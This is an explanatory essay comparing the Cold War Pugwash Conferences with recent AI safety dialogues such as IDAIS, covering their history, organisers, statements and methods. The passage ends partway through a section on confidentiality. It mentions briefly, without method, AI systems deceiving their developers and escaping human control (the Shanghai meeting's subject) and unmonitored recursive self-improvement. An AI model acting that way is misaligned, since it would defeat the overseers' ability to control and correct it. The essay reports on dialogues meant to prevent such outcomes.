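# AI Safety Dialogues Modeled on the Pugwash Conferences

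## What the Pugwash Conferences were

The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs are unofficial meetings where scientists, policy experts and former officials discuss nuclear weapons and other dangers. They began in 1957 and took their name from the fishing village in Nova Scotia, Canada, where the first one took place. During the Cold War, they gave scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and Europe a regular occasion to discuss the arms race without speaking for their governments. People usually call both the meetings and the organisation behind them Pugwash. The organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995 and is still active.

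Since 2023, scientists from China, North America and Europe have held similar meetings about advanced artificial intelligence. The main series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and organisers or commentators have presented these talks as successors to Pugwash. How alike they are depends on what Pugwash was, and its history is more complicated than the familiar story of scientists who put politics aside for the good of humanity.

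### The Manifesto and the first meeting

In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in the Pacific under the code name Castle Bravo. The explosion was much larger than its designers expected, and radioactive fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat in supposedly safe waters. The crew developed radiation sickness and one man died. Governments had developed the hydrogen bomb quickly and in secret. *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War* (Kraft, Nehring and Sachse, 2018) describes how, after the accident, newspapers around the world wrote about fallout and scientists disputed the official claim that it posed little danger to health.

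Sixteen months later, on 9 July 1955, the British philosopher Bertrand Russell read the *Russell-Einstein Manifesto* to the press in London. Eleven people had signed it, including nine Nobel laureates, among them Albert Einstein, who had died that spring. The manifesto (Russell and Einstein, 1955) warned of "universal death" in a nuclear war and called on scientists to "assemble in conference" to appraise the danger.

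The statement's signatories attracted as much notice as its wording. Russell was a staunch anti-communist, but he worked closely on the statement with the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, a communist and the president of the communist-dominated World Peace Council. Leopold Infeld signed from Poland, but Russell had to tell the journalists that he had failed to get any Soviet signatures. The historian Geoffrey Roberts traces the partnership between Russell and Joliot-Curie in a chapter of Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), a collection of essays on the early years of Pugwash.

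Russell spoke at a preliminary gathering in London in August 1955, which a Soviet delegation attended, but the conference that the signatories had called for took two years to convene. It ran into what McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* describes as organisational and political difficulties. One of them was sponsorship. Russell wanted a meeting that nobody could dismiss as a left-wing front, which ruled out help from the World Federation of Scientific Workers, the communist-led body that Joliot-Curie also presided over. The Canadian-American steel magnate Cyrus Eaton eventually paid for the conference and lent his estate in Pugwash.

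Twenty-two scientists, four of them Soviet, attended the first Pugwash conference in July 1957. They came from Australia, Austria, Britain, Canada, China, France, Japan, Poland, the Soviet Union and the United States. They aimed to influence governments, keep a channel open among scientists, and educate the public. The physicist Zhou Peiyuan came from China and attended several of the next conferences, but after the Moscow conference of 1960 the Chinese government kept its scientists away until 1985. For most of the Cold War, Pugwash was therefore a dialogue between the Soviet bloc and the West, without China.

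The founders of Pugwash conceived and organized the conferences, but Soviet scientists could hardly have attended a few years earlier, before the political thaw of the mid-1950s. Stalin died in 1953, and under Nikita Khrushchev the Soviet government allowed more contact with foreigners. In 1955 American and Soviet leaders met in Geneva for the first time in ten years, and a conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy brought scientists from both blocs to the same city. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose *Unarmed Forces* (1999) is the standard study of the Soviet side, regards this thaw as a precondition for any dialogue among scientists.

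### How one meeting became an organisation

Before they left Nova Scotia, the participants set up a five-member Continuing Committee, chaired by Russell, to arrange further conferences. The other members were Cecil Powell and Joseph Rotblat, both physicists working in Britain; the American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch; and the Soviet physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn. The committee first met in December 1957, shortly after disarmament talks at the United Nations had broken down, and called a second conference for the following spring.

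The committee chose the place, programme and guests, and balanced its own membership between the blocs. In 1958 it grew to nine members, three each from Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1962 each of those countries gave up a seat, and those seats went to Eastern Europe, Western Europe, and India or Japan. Rotblat, a Pole by birth, was secretary general from 1959 to 1973. He had worked on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to *Dialogue Across Divides* (Christiansen and Simonen, 2025), he was the only member of the project to leave on grounds of conscience.

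Despite this structure, Pugwash had no formal members. Anyone who had attended a conference was a "Pugwashite", and an invitation one year did not guarantee another the next. For decades, until 1991, the leaders also refused to register with the United Nations as a non-governmental organisation, because they feared losing their independence and their ability to react quickly in a crisis.

The third conference, in Austria in September 1958, produced a founding text, the Vienna Declaration. Its seven sections covered the need to end war, the conditions for ending the arms race, the likely course of a world war, the hazards of bomb tests, scientific cooperation, peaceful technology and the responsibilities of scientists. The committee also asked for national groups. Ten existed by 1962 and thirty by 1971, many of them based in their country's academy of sciences. Each group followed nuclear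 developments in its own country and reported to the committee, so Pugwash's work continued between conferences.

From 1959 the conferences took place every year and lasted three to five days. Participants circulated papers in advance and argued over them in private, and afterwards the organisers published a statement of the main findings and recommendations. Attendance rose from 22 in 1957 to 175 at the London conference of 1962. Because a gathering of that size suits speeches better than detailed analysis, the organisers added smaller formats. Working groups became a regular part of the programme in 1961. Study groups on subjects including European security and biological weapons followed in 1964, and much of the technical discussion moved into them. By 2025 Christiansen and Simonen counted close to 500 meetings of all kinds.

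Pugwash gained respectability slowly. In 1961 a US congressional subcommittee described it in a report as a dangerous communist front. Yet in the same years Western governments began to see some use in a forum where Soviet scientists talked, and people close to power, such as Henry Kissinger and the presidential science adviser Jerome Wiesner, began to attend. Supporters nominated Pugwash twice for the Nobel Peace Prize in the 1960s without success. In 1995 the Norwegian committee divided the prize between Pugwash and Rotblat for their efforts "to diminish the part played by nuclear arms in international politics". Evangelista notes that even then the old accusation of serving Moscow had not quite gone away. The prize is good evidence of Pugwash's standing but weaker evidence of its results, and historians still disagree about how much it contributed to the treaties on nuclear tests and missile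 defence.

After the Cold War ended, Pugwash looked for new work, and after 2002 it turned to regional conflicts in the Middle East and South Asia. Some of its older members disliked the change because they thought it had displaced East-West arms control. Pugwash has since taken up artificial intelligence as well, and in July 2026 it reported on a workshop in Rome about AI and nuclear weapons.

### Track II dialogue and the theory behind Pugwash

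Pugwash was an early case of what specialists now call track II dialogue, meaning talks between people from rival countries who speak for themselves and not for their governments. In official diplomacy, or track I, diplomats have instructions, and other governments may hold their countries to any concession they make. A physicist who attends as a private person can try out an idea, hear why the other side would reject it, and drop it without consequences for anyone. In 1967, Rotblat described Pugwash as an unofficial channel for airing ideas before governments took them up.

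Participants spoke for themselves, but Rotblat also insisted that the meetings were never purely academic, since most participants advised policymakers or could reach them. A track II participant therefore needs to be independent enough of government to speak freely, but close enough to it that officials will listen afterwards. These requirements are in tension, and every dialogue of this type has to balance them.

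The founders thought scientists were well suited to this work because scientists everywhere learn the same methods and use the same technical language. They reasoned that scientists could therefore examine a shared danger together and reach conclusions on the evidence, even when their governments were enemies, and then explain those conclusions to officials at home who trusted them. For example, the number of inspections needed to catch a country cheating on a nuclear test ban depends in large part on what instruments can detect and at what distance, and an American and a Soviet physicist ought to be able to agree on that part. In the Vienna Declaration the participants wrote that scientists with different allegiances "easily find a common basis of understanding", and Rabinowitch later spoke of "a vague but real worldwide community".

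Gottstein gives the fullest defence of the idea in *Scientific Culture and Its Role in International Negotiations*. He was a physicist who spent some years as science attaché at the West German embassy in Washington, and he compares scientists with the diplomats and politicians he met there. He says scientists respect facts, distinguish assumptions from findings, think in probabilities, and change their opinions when proved wrong. They also expect cheating to be discovered, because other scientists try to repeat their results. And they can think in decades, since they do not have to win the next election.

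Gottstein also acknowledges that scientists often know too little about politics and propose technical solutions that ignore the people who would have to accept them. His best example of easy agreement supports the theory less than he thinks. He recalls that physicists from different countries used to divide up data and time at the large particle accelerators smoothly, and he credits their common culture. But he adds that they all wanted a successful experiment. Rival nuclear powers have no such common goal, or they share one (avoiding a war) alongside several goals that conflict.

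Evangelista raises a more damaging difficulty in his commentary at the end of the volume by Kraft and Sachse. Scientists disagreed on the very questions where scientific method should have helped most. They could not agree on how many inspections a test ban required, or whether a defence against ballistic missiles could work. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller, both senior veterans of the Manhattan Project, took opposite sides on each question. Both had ample expertise and both were American, so the Cold War divide cannot explain their disagreement. Evangelista also doubts that scientists have a special gift for crossing borders. Musicians and artists could also claim to share a universal language, and contacts among social scientists helped to shape the reforms of Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader.

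The last step was for participants to take their insights home, and Gottstein writes that these tended to reach policymakers quickly. His source is a description issued by Pugwash's own central office, which is weak evidence by itself. Particular cases are better evidence. In June 1967, a small Pugwash meeting in Paris discussed how to stop the escalation of the Vietnam War. Two of the French participants had personal connections to Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, and messages passed between Hanoi and Washington through them and Kissinger. Robert McNamara, then the American defence secretary, later credited these contacts with preparing the ground for negotiations. The channel clearly worked in this case, but mainly because of whom the participants knew rather than their scientific method.

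### National loyalties at the table

Kraft and Sachse used archival records to examine how the ideal fared in practice, and they conclude that national and ideological loyalties "proved impossible to relinquish". Participants repeatedly postured along bloc lines, especially during crises. When Pugwash met in Vermont in September 1961, the Soviet Union had just resumed nuclear tests, and Rotblat recalled that this cast a shadow over the discussions.

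Soviet scientists came with their government's approval and under its supervision, as Western participants knew. Pressure on the American scientists was less open. Paul Rubinson, a historian who contributed a chapter on the United States to the same volume, gives an example from 1964, when McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, refused to arrange the customary presidential greeting to the conference. The American physicists took this as a warning. Bernard Feld of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who later became secretary general of Pugwash, admitted in a letter that at the next conference, in Venice, he had taken "much more of the 'establishment' attitude" than he normally would. Nobody had instructed him to do so, but he felt that Washington was testing the group.

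In Kraft and Sachse's view, the leaders of Pugwash knew that the ideal of a scientific community above nations was out of reach, but used it as a myth that the project could not do without. It gave scientists a reason to come and something to be loyal to besides their own state. It also helped, "perhaps", to preserve goodwill through the bad years. The caution is justified, since goodwill leaves few traces in an archive and the leaders of Pugwash avoided putting sensitive matters on paper. Other things may explain the goodwill just as well. The founders were mostly physicists of about the same age who had started their careers in the 1930s and lived through the same war, and the members of the committee saw each other two or three times a year. Rotblat and Rabinowitch became close to Aleksandr Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, and friendships like these grow out of repeated meetings, whatever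 the participants believe about science.

If scientists bring their national loyalties to a meeting, then much of whatever Pugwash achieved must have come from how its founders arranged the meetings. Anyone who wants to copy them has four decisions to make. The first is how to run the meeting, including who pays, what stays confidential, and how much time people spend in small groups or on walks. The second is whom to invite, and whether eminence, technical knowledge or access to power should count most. The third is how to connect the meeting to governments, which worked very differently for Pugwash in Moscow and in Washington. The fourth is what the meeting should produce. Pugwash published many signed public statements, which are the most visible product, but Rotblat thought in 1958 that holding the meetings was as important as anything on their agenda.

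## Which AI dialogues claim the Pugwash model

People call a dialogue "a Pugwash for AI" for different reasons. Sometimes its organisers or proposers name Pugwash as their model. Sometimes the organisers have studied earlier meetings of this type and borrowed from them without saying much about it. Sometimes only a commentator makes the comparison, which may reveal little about the organisers' intentions. The claim is most explicit in two essays from 2023 and 2024 that propose such dialogues. It is much weaker for IDAIS, the series that actually met. The Pugwash organisation also works on AI, but on a different part of the subject.

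### Two proposals for a new Pugwash

In *AI's Pugwash Moment*, published in July 2023, three months before IDAIS first met, Anne-Marie Slaughter and Fadi Chehadé called for a new Pugwash movement devoted to AI. Slaughter ran New America, a think tank, and had directed policy planning at the US State Department. Chehadé had been president of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. They saw both AI and nuclear weapons as threats to human existence. But they thought that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, promised as much good as harm, and that its power to destroy was still "more theoretical than real". They wanted scientists, philosophers, ethicists and humanitarians from every continent to agree on a framework for governing AI.

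This movement would have had less to invent than the original Pugwash, because governments and international bodies had already produced scores of principles and guidelines, including the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in the United States and a UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics. Slaughter and Chehadé therefore wanted the new movement to connect the people behind these efforts, help them agree on which measures were necessary, and make sure somebody carried them out.

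Most of their essay is about which institutions could do this. They start from four tasks that a group of AI scholars had listed that month: spreading useful technology, harmonising regulation, making development and use safe, and managing geopolitical risks. For safety, they describe a central hub that would collect evidence of harm, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change collects climate research. Such a hub cannot act quickly on what it learns, so they say the world also needs a body with the power to decide, like an effective UN Security Council. To spread the benefits, they suggest a network with many local members and a few hubs that turn ideas into projects.

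For regulation, Slaughter and Chehadé want a looser arrangement modeled on how the internet is governed. Several separate bodies look after the internet's standards and addresses, and companies, engineers, governments and civic groups all help write the rules. They think this arrangement can also withstand political pressure. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Ukrainian authorities unsuccessfully pressed ICANN to remove Russia's ".ru" domain from the internet's master directory, which twelve institutions in four countries manage.

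The essay takes little from Pugwash except its name. The scientists who met in 1957 had no power to implement anything, and nobody expected them to coordinate regulators. Of the four tasks, managing geopolitical risks is the closest to what Pugwash did, and the only one for which Slaughter and Chehadé propose no network. Their proposal looks much more like ICANN, which Chehadé ran from 2012 to 2016.

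Nine months later, Chehadé (2024) published a different plan. *Scientists inspired the right guardrails for nuclear energy* called for a "Pugwash Conference for AI scientists" with no more than two dozen participants, close to the 22 who went to Nova Scotia. They should come from all the main countries that develop advanced AI, and the public should be able to trust that commercial interests and geopolitical pressure do not influence them. His model participant is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google to speak freely about the promise and dangers of AI.

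Chehadé wants scientists to write the first framework because he thinks governments and companies are poorly suited to do it. Governments write rules too slowly, he argues, and he expected the European Union's AI Act to be outdated by the time it took effect. Their rules also apply only within their borders, which the technology crosses. He expects most companies to give safety a low priority because they are in a race. Both groups may also misuse AI for surveillance, warfare or influencing the public, and he thinks they need restraint more than anyone. Under his plan, companies would adopt the scientists' framework voluntarily, and governments would turn it into law only where that proved necessary.

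His three precedents are Pugwash, the 1975 Asilomar conference where biologists agreed on guidelines for experiments with DNA, and the work of Vint Cerf and the other scientists who shaped the internet's protocols. The biologists and the internet's designers were writing rules for their own work, but governments controlled nuclear weapons, and any influence the Pugwash physicists had depended on officials who would listen. Pugwash was never free of geopolitical pressure, and complete freedom from it might have made the meetings useless. AI scientists are somewhere between the physicists and the other two groups, since many build the systems but work for companies that decide what to release.

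The two designs are nearly opposite, although Chehadé contributed to both. In the first, governments, companies and civic groups take part from the beginning, and the network is useful because it is broad. In the second, a small group finishes its work before governments and companies have any role. His accounts of the internet's history also differ. In 2023, he and Slaughter wrote that researchers had built its institutions with support from the American government and early internet businesses. In 2024, he credited the scientists without mentioning their supporters, and he does not explain the change.

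Chehadé wrote on 26 April 2024 that the world urgently needed such a conference. He did not mention IDAIS, which had held its second meeting in Beijing six weeks earlier and issued a statement that Hinton signed.

### How IDAIS began

The first IDAIS meeting took place in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, ran it with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Ditchley Foundation. Four scientists convened it. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University have won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. Stuart Russell founded the Berkeley centre. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, was the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua. According to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global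 Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety*, the four scientists wanted to build a shared understanding of the risks, inform talks between governments and prepare for further cooperation.

Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk helped develop that meeting and then co-founded the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which has run the series since. SAIF started in 2023 as a "fiscally sponsored project" of FAR.AI, an arrangement in which an established charity lends its legal status to a project that does not yet have its own. FAR.AI's accounts differ slightly on when SAIF left. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the separation to the second half of 2024, while *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) announced in May 2025 that the transfer was complete. The two organisations have stayed close, and FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, sits on SAIF's board in a personal capacity.

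A committee of scientists ran the Pugwash conferences, whereas IDAIS has four scientists as conveners and a separate staff organisation, SAIF, that runs the dialogues. FAR.AI's profile *Fynn Heide* shows that SAIF's executive director previously researched Chinese technology policy. That is arguably better preparation for running a dialogue with China than a career in computer science.

IDAIS describes the first four meetings on its website. Tsinghua AIR, the institute that Zhang founded, gives the dates and hosts of the fifth in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), whose title concerns preventing large-scale harm to society from AI-driven attacks.

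| Date | Place | Hosts | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | FAR.AI, Center for Human-Compatible AI, Ditchley Foundation | Risks from advanced AI in general |
| 10–11 March 2024 | Beijing | SAIF, Beijing Academy of AI | Red lines for AI development |
| 5–8 September 2024 | Venice | SAIF, Berggruen Institute | How to enforce the red lines |
| 22–25 July 2025 | Shanghai | SAIF, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Deception by AI systems and their escape from human control |
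| 17–19 April 2026 | Royal Society, London | SAIF, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse with the help of AI |

FAR.AI's announcement gives 6 September as the start of the Venice meeting, a day later than the table does. London appears to be the latest meeting. Tsinghua AIR counted five meetings in late May 2026, and there is no sign of a sixth since.

IDAIS met three times in its first eleven months and then slowed to a little more than one meeting a year. Pugwash slowed similarly after its first three conferences. IDAIS has met only in Britain, Italy and China, never in the United States. Its partner organisations usually have a direct link to the participants. For example, Yao is dean of the Qi Zhi Institute, and Dawn Nakagawa, the president of the Berggruen Institute, signed the Venice statement.

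IDAIS does not quite fit either of the proposals for a new Pugwash. It is close to the size Chehadé asked for, since between 19 and 32 people signed each of the first four statements, including a few of the organisers' staff. The Beijing meeting also followed his sequence, because the scientists agreed on their red lines on the first day and took them to officials and company heads on the second. But it would fail his test of independence, because the chief executive of the Chinese AI company Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok, signed in Beijing.

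### Who compares IDAIS with Pugwash

The organisers of IDAIS say almost nothing about Pugwash in public. FAR.AI did not mention it when announcing the first meeting. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), its announcement about the Beijing meeting, and *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), about the Venice meeting, do not mention it either. Nor do Safe AI Forum's *Our mission*, IDAIS's page about its first four meetings, or the statement that participants signed in London. Participants quoted in FAR.AI's announcements did not mention Pugwash either. After Beijing, Bengio spoke of an extraordinary opportunity to bring together experts from China and the West, and after Venice, Zhang praised the series for improving people's understanding of extreme risks.

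The Beijing statement comes closest to an explicit claim. Its signatories wrote that international coordination had "helped avert thermonuclear catastrophe" during the Cold War, and that humanity needed to coordinate again. Readers who know the history will think of Pugwash, but the signatories credited scientists and governments together, and their sentence fits the official talks on nuclear tests equally well.

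Later statements contain different lessons from the nuclear age. In Venice the signatories recalled that trusted verification methods had allowed states to make agreements despite geopolitical tensions. In London they drew on civilian nuclear power instead of arms control. They cited the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which damaged the industry's reputation for decades, and feared that an AI catastrophe would do the same to AI.

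It is not clear why the organisers avoid the name, and the explanations here are guesses. Pugwash may mean less in China, whose government kept its scientists away from the conferences for about 25 years. The organisers may also prefer not to present AI as a weapon, or China and the West as Cold War enemies. Or they may just want to describe a new project in its own terms.

There is better evidence that the people behind SAIF had studied meetings of the same type as Pugwash. Heide, one of SAIF's founders, co-wrote *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), a guide for organisers that draws on research about comparable past events and on the literature about track II diplomacy. It came out on 31 October 2023, in the same month as the first IDAIS meeting. Heide therefore knew this research early on, but this does not show that he took any particular feature of IDAIS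 from Pugwash.

The full comparison comes from Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of the magazine *Noema*. His article *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, written just after the Venice meeting, begins with the Russell-Einstein Manifesto and the first Pugwash conference, then introduces IDAIS as a "similarly urgent exchange across divides". Gardels co-founded and still advises the Berggruen Institute, which hosted the meeting with SAIF and lent it a building, so his article shows how someone close to one of the hosts saw the meeting. He does not say that SAIF designed it on the Pugwash model.

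Gardels also gets some of the history wrong. He says the first IDAIS meeting took place at Bletchley Park, but it was held at Ditchley Park. He probably confused it with the British government's AI Safety Summit, which opened at Bletchley Park on 1 November 2023. He says about thirty scientists attended the first Pugwash conference, but there were 22. And he calls the Venice recommendations the first consensus between leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI, although many of the same people had signed the red lines in Beijing six months earlier.

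Gardels defends the parallel by observing that, with both nuclear weapons and AI, a gap opened between the scientists who first developed the technology and the people who later built it at scale. The scientists feared it most, while the others stood to gain power or profit. He concludes that only a group of disinterested scientists, with inside knowledge of the technology and the moral authority this gives them, has a chance of correcting the imbalance.

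The first half of this is persuasive. Hinton and Bengio helped invent the methods behind today's AI, much as several early Pugwashites had worked on the bomb or the physics behind it, and people listen to their warnings partly for that reason. "Disinterested" is harder to accept, because the signatories in Venice included the chief scientist of Zhipu AI and a researcher at the American AI company Anthropic, and both companies compete at the frontier. Pugwash was not disinterested either, since its participants kept their national loyalties. Gardels also credits Pugwash with influence on a series of treaties, from the test ban to the conventions on chemical and biological weapons, but historians don't agree that its influence extended to all of them.

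The description of IDAIS as "modelled on Pugwash" comes mostly from outsiders. The organisers have not claimed a likeness, so any evidence of one has to come from how the meetings work.

### What Pugwash itself does on AI

Pugwash itself has treated AI mainly as a nuclear problem. Its stated mission is now to reduce and eventually eliminate the risk of war and the threats from weapons of mass destruction and "emerging technologies". Its work on these technologies includes AI, outer space and cyber operations. In January 2025 it co-hosted a webinar, "Autonomous Armageddon", about the use of AI in nuclear weapons systems. It has also held a meeting in Beijing on nuclear risk and disruptive technologies. Its AI programme is small, and the only items filed under AI on its website are the webinar, the appointment of a research fellow and two events in Italy in July 2026.

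The smaller of these events was a one-day consultation in Rome on 13 July. Pugwash's *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* reports that 20 specialists from computer science, physics, international law, geopolitics and industry took part. They discussed the general challenges of AI, its use in early warning and in nuclear command and control (the systems through which leaders order or prevent a launch), its possible value for arms control, and lessons from the history of arms control for governing AI. Pugwash published a summary of the range of views and said it should not be read as a consensus.

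Much of the discussion concerned what it means for a person to control a nuclear decision. The participants thought it was not enough to keep a human "in the loop", a common answer in which a machine can recommend a launch but only a person can order it. If an AI system selects the information, frames the options and leaves a few minutes to choose, the person who approves its recommendation has control in name only. Real control requires leaders to understand the system, question its output, consult an independent assessment, and have the authority and time to refuse. AI may not even save time, because checking its analysis can use up the minutes gained by producing it faster.

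AI could also help arms control by searching satellite images, looking for signs of a nuclear test, and supplementing inspections where a country restricts access. But the participants pointed out that a country that can see its rival's forces in detail, without the rival's consent, may also be able to target them. The rival then has a reason to hide its weapons or use them early. The participants concluded that arms control should create predictability and restraint, and that more information does not always help with either.

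They doubted that the old treaties offered a template for AI. Because AI is a general-purpose technology and private companies develop much of it, they expected several layers of specific rules to work better than one treaty or institution. They thought those rules should cover the use of AI in weapons rather than all AI development. Their examples include stronger authentication of orders, limits on silent software updates, and agreements between countries not to attack each other's nuclear command systems. They also thought countries could agree early on a basic norm that AI must never take the final decision to use nuclear weapons, even before anyone knows how to verify compliance.

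### The Nobel laureates' assembly and the Rome Declaration

The next day, some of the same subjects came up at a much larger gathering, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War, which ran from 14 to 16 July. The Vatican hosted the first two days at Castel Gandolfo, and the last session took place at Rome's City Hall. Pugwash was a partner but did not start the project. *Global Nobel Laureates Call for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW, 2026), names the initiators as IPPNW, which has won the Nobel Peace Prize, and the Nobel Laureates Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War.

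The second of these had held its first meeting a year earlier at the University of Chicago, with about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts. Pugwash's *Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) lists Pugwash among the hosts and traces the idea to two physics laureates, Brian Schmidt and David Gross. The Chicago meeting was about nuclear war, with AI as a side topic that participants asked states to discuss more, but by 2026 AI was in the title.

 
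Clarke (2026), in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, counted more than 200 participants at the 2026 assembly. They included laureates in peace, medicine, economics and physics, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, nuclear researchers from over 30 institutions, and religious leaders of several faiths. On the last day they issued the Rome Declaration, which the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) sets out under six principles:

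1. Disarming the next arms race. Governments, AI developers and researchers should share the benefits of AI and hold back its most destabilising uses.
2. Responsible development. Developers should publish the principles that guide their models and accept liability when the models do not follow them. Nobody should begin fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless they can monitor and halt it.
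3. Responsible use. An automated system should never take the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon, and a treaty should prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems.
4. Responsible governance. Governments, companies and international organisations should make a coordinated slowdown of frontier AI possible, with shared means of verification and evaluation.
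5. Responsible leadership. Young people everywhere should learn about nuclear weapons, AI and other catastrophic threats, and have a part in dealing with them.
6. Nuclear disarmament. States should negotiate the verifiable elimination of nuclear weapons by an agreed date, and meanwhile lower alert levels and give leaders more time to decide.

The third principle is the most specific demand about AI and nuclear weapons, but it is still vague. The signatories do not say which kinds of integration are reckless, or what they mean by the "meaningful human control" that the treaty should protect. The Pugwash consultation had gone further on this point. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a European security group, called the declaration a useful starting point but said its practical value would depend on whether governments turned it into rules.

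The fourth principle is in some tension with the consultation. On 13 July the specialists in Rome advised against trying to regulate all AI development, and three days later the assembly, with Pugwash as a partner, called for a way to slow the development of frontier AI. The two positions can both hold, since frontier AI is only part of AI and the consultation did not set Pugwash policy. But they suggest that Pugwash has not decided whether its concern is AI in weapons or advanced AI in general.

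From the start, IDAIS participants have worried about what a very capable AI system might do, or help someone do, such as deceive its developers, escape their control or design a pathogen. For Pugwash the main danger is still nuclear war, and AI matters because it could make one more likely. Even a fairly simple system that does exactly what its operators want could raise that risk if it leaves a president four minutes to decide instead of ten. The Rome Declaration brings the two agendas closer, because its clause on recursive self-improvement resembles one of the IDAIS red lines from Beijing.

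The participants differ too. IDAIS consists mainly of computer scientists, with some governance experts, and its organisers stress that they come from China and the West. Clarke describes the assembly's participants by profession and faith, and does not mention a balance between rival countries. The assembly also sought publicity for its own sake. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* lists public awareness and momentum as one of the assembly's two purposes, and the participants presented their declaration at a press conference. IDAIS also publishes its statements, but its participants work on them in a small group and then take them directly to officials and executives.

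The assembly has more in common with the manifesto of 1955 than with the conference of 1957, because the assembly and the manifesto both put famous names behind a short public text. The laureates in Rome ended theirs with the manifesto's appeal to "remember your humanity, and forget the rest". IDAIS is closer to the 1957 conference in Nova Scotia, where a few scientists from rival countries talked in private and then published what they could agree on. Pugwash's own consultation in Rome was about the same size as the 1957 conference, but its participants did not try to agree on a text.

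## How the meetings are run

IDAIS publishes short accounts of its meetings, which list the subjects, the hosts and some of the participants but include little about the rules. The most useful source on the rules is a 2023 guide for organisers of AI safety dialogues, whose third author, Fynn Heide, went on to co-found SAIF. Guest and colleagues give advice on topics from funding to translation, and support many of their recommendations with examples of what went well or badly at Pugwash.

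### The 2023 guide and its evidence

Guest and colleagues envisioned meetings whose participants would come from at least the United States and China, speak for themselves, and mostly have a technical background in AI. The participants would discuss catastrophes that could follow if very capable AI systems pursued goals their makers did not intend, a problem called misalignment.

Hardly anyone had written about such meetings, so the paper draws on three cases in which people from countries on bad terms tried to reduce the dangers of a powerful technology: Pugwash during the Cold War, the 1975 Asilomar conference on DNA research, and a series of workshops on AI ethics that has brought together participants from Eastern and Western countries since 2019. It relies mainly on Pugwash, which seemed the most relevant and which historians have written about extensively. It also draws on two handbooks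 on track II diplomacy by experienced practitioners, Burgess and Burgess (2010) and Jones (2015), and on its authors' own knowledge of AI governance.

The paper acknowledges several weaknesses in this evidence. Its search for past cases was not systematic, and its authors had limited experience of AI safety dialogues. Lessons from the Cold War may no longer hold. Few Chinese scientists took part in Pugwash, although the paper suggests that the Soviet Union of that time may resemble today's China more than Cold War China does. The handbooks deal mostly with violent conflicts, often between groups within one country. The paper therefore advises organisers to ignore a recommendation if the reason behind it does not apply to their meeting.

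Another problem, which they do not discuss, is that Pugwash combined secrecy, parties, eminent guests and decades-long friendships, and nobody ever ran a version without one of these for comparison. Its history can show that a dialogue can last with these features, but not that it needs any one of them.

The dates don't support treating the guide as the blueprint for IDAIS. The guide came out on 31 October 2023, the same day as the first IDAIS statement, but the meeting was earlier. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, dates it to 18–20 October. Heide helped develop that meeting, at Ditchley Park, so he may have tried out ideas there that he was about to publish, or he may have added lessons from it to the guide. The guide and the meeting may also both just reflect common practice in track II diplomacy. The evidence for a connection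 is that Heide worked on both and that the guide's advice closely matches what IDAIS does.

### What the authors took from Pugwash

Guest and colleagues want participants to investigate a problem together instead of bargaining on behalf of their countries. Pugwash is their main precedent, because its organisers presented the conferences as scientific and encouraged participants to think of themselves as scientists first. Guest and colleagues concede that the reality often fell short, but write that the cooperative atmosphere was still "somewhat helpful". Their source, Kraft and Sachse, wrote only that it "perhaps" helped.

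Jones writes in his handbook that, in his experience, a dialogue works better when both sides analyse the causes of a dispute together than when they repeat their positions. Facilitators can help by asking open questions, or by restating a participant's view before anyone answers it. Jones once ran a meeting where each group thought its own country's politics were messy and the other's were orderly, so each expected the other to act first. He broke the deadlock by pointing this out. Guest and colleagues also recommend technical discussions, because technical questions more often have right answers. That may be optimistic, since American physicists disagreed over test-ban inspections and missile defence.

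If the whole group is stuck, the authors suggest giving the question to a few people who are likely to get on. Jones's example is a group of Indian and Pakistani submariners, who have their work in common even if their governments are enemies. Pugwash also used working groups to analyse complicated arms control questions in more detail. IDAIS meetings have stayed small enough that they may not need working groups.

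The guide follows Pugwash closely on confidentiality. It recommends the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. The committee that ran Pugwash considered the rule essential, and according to Kraft and Sachse it became a habit among the scientists. The committee also set aside small private rooms at its conference venues for unplanned conversations. Guest and colleagues add that the rule can keep a good proposal from being judged by the reputation of whoever first made it. They acknowledge that it also makes people less accountable for what they say, and they would not recommend it for every meeting between governments.

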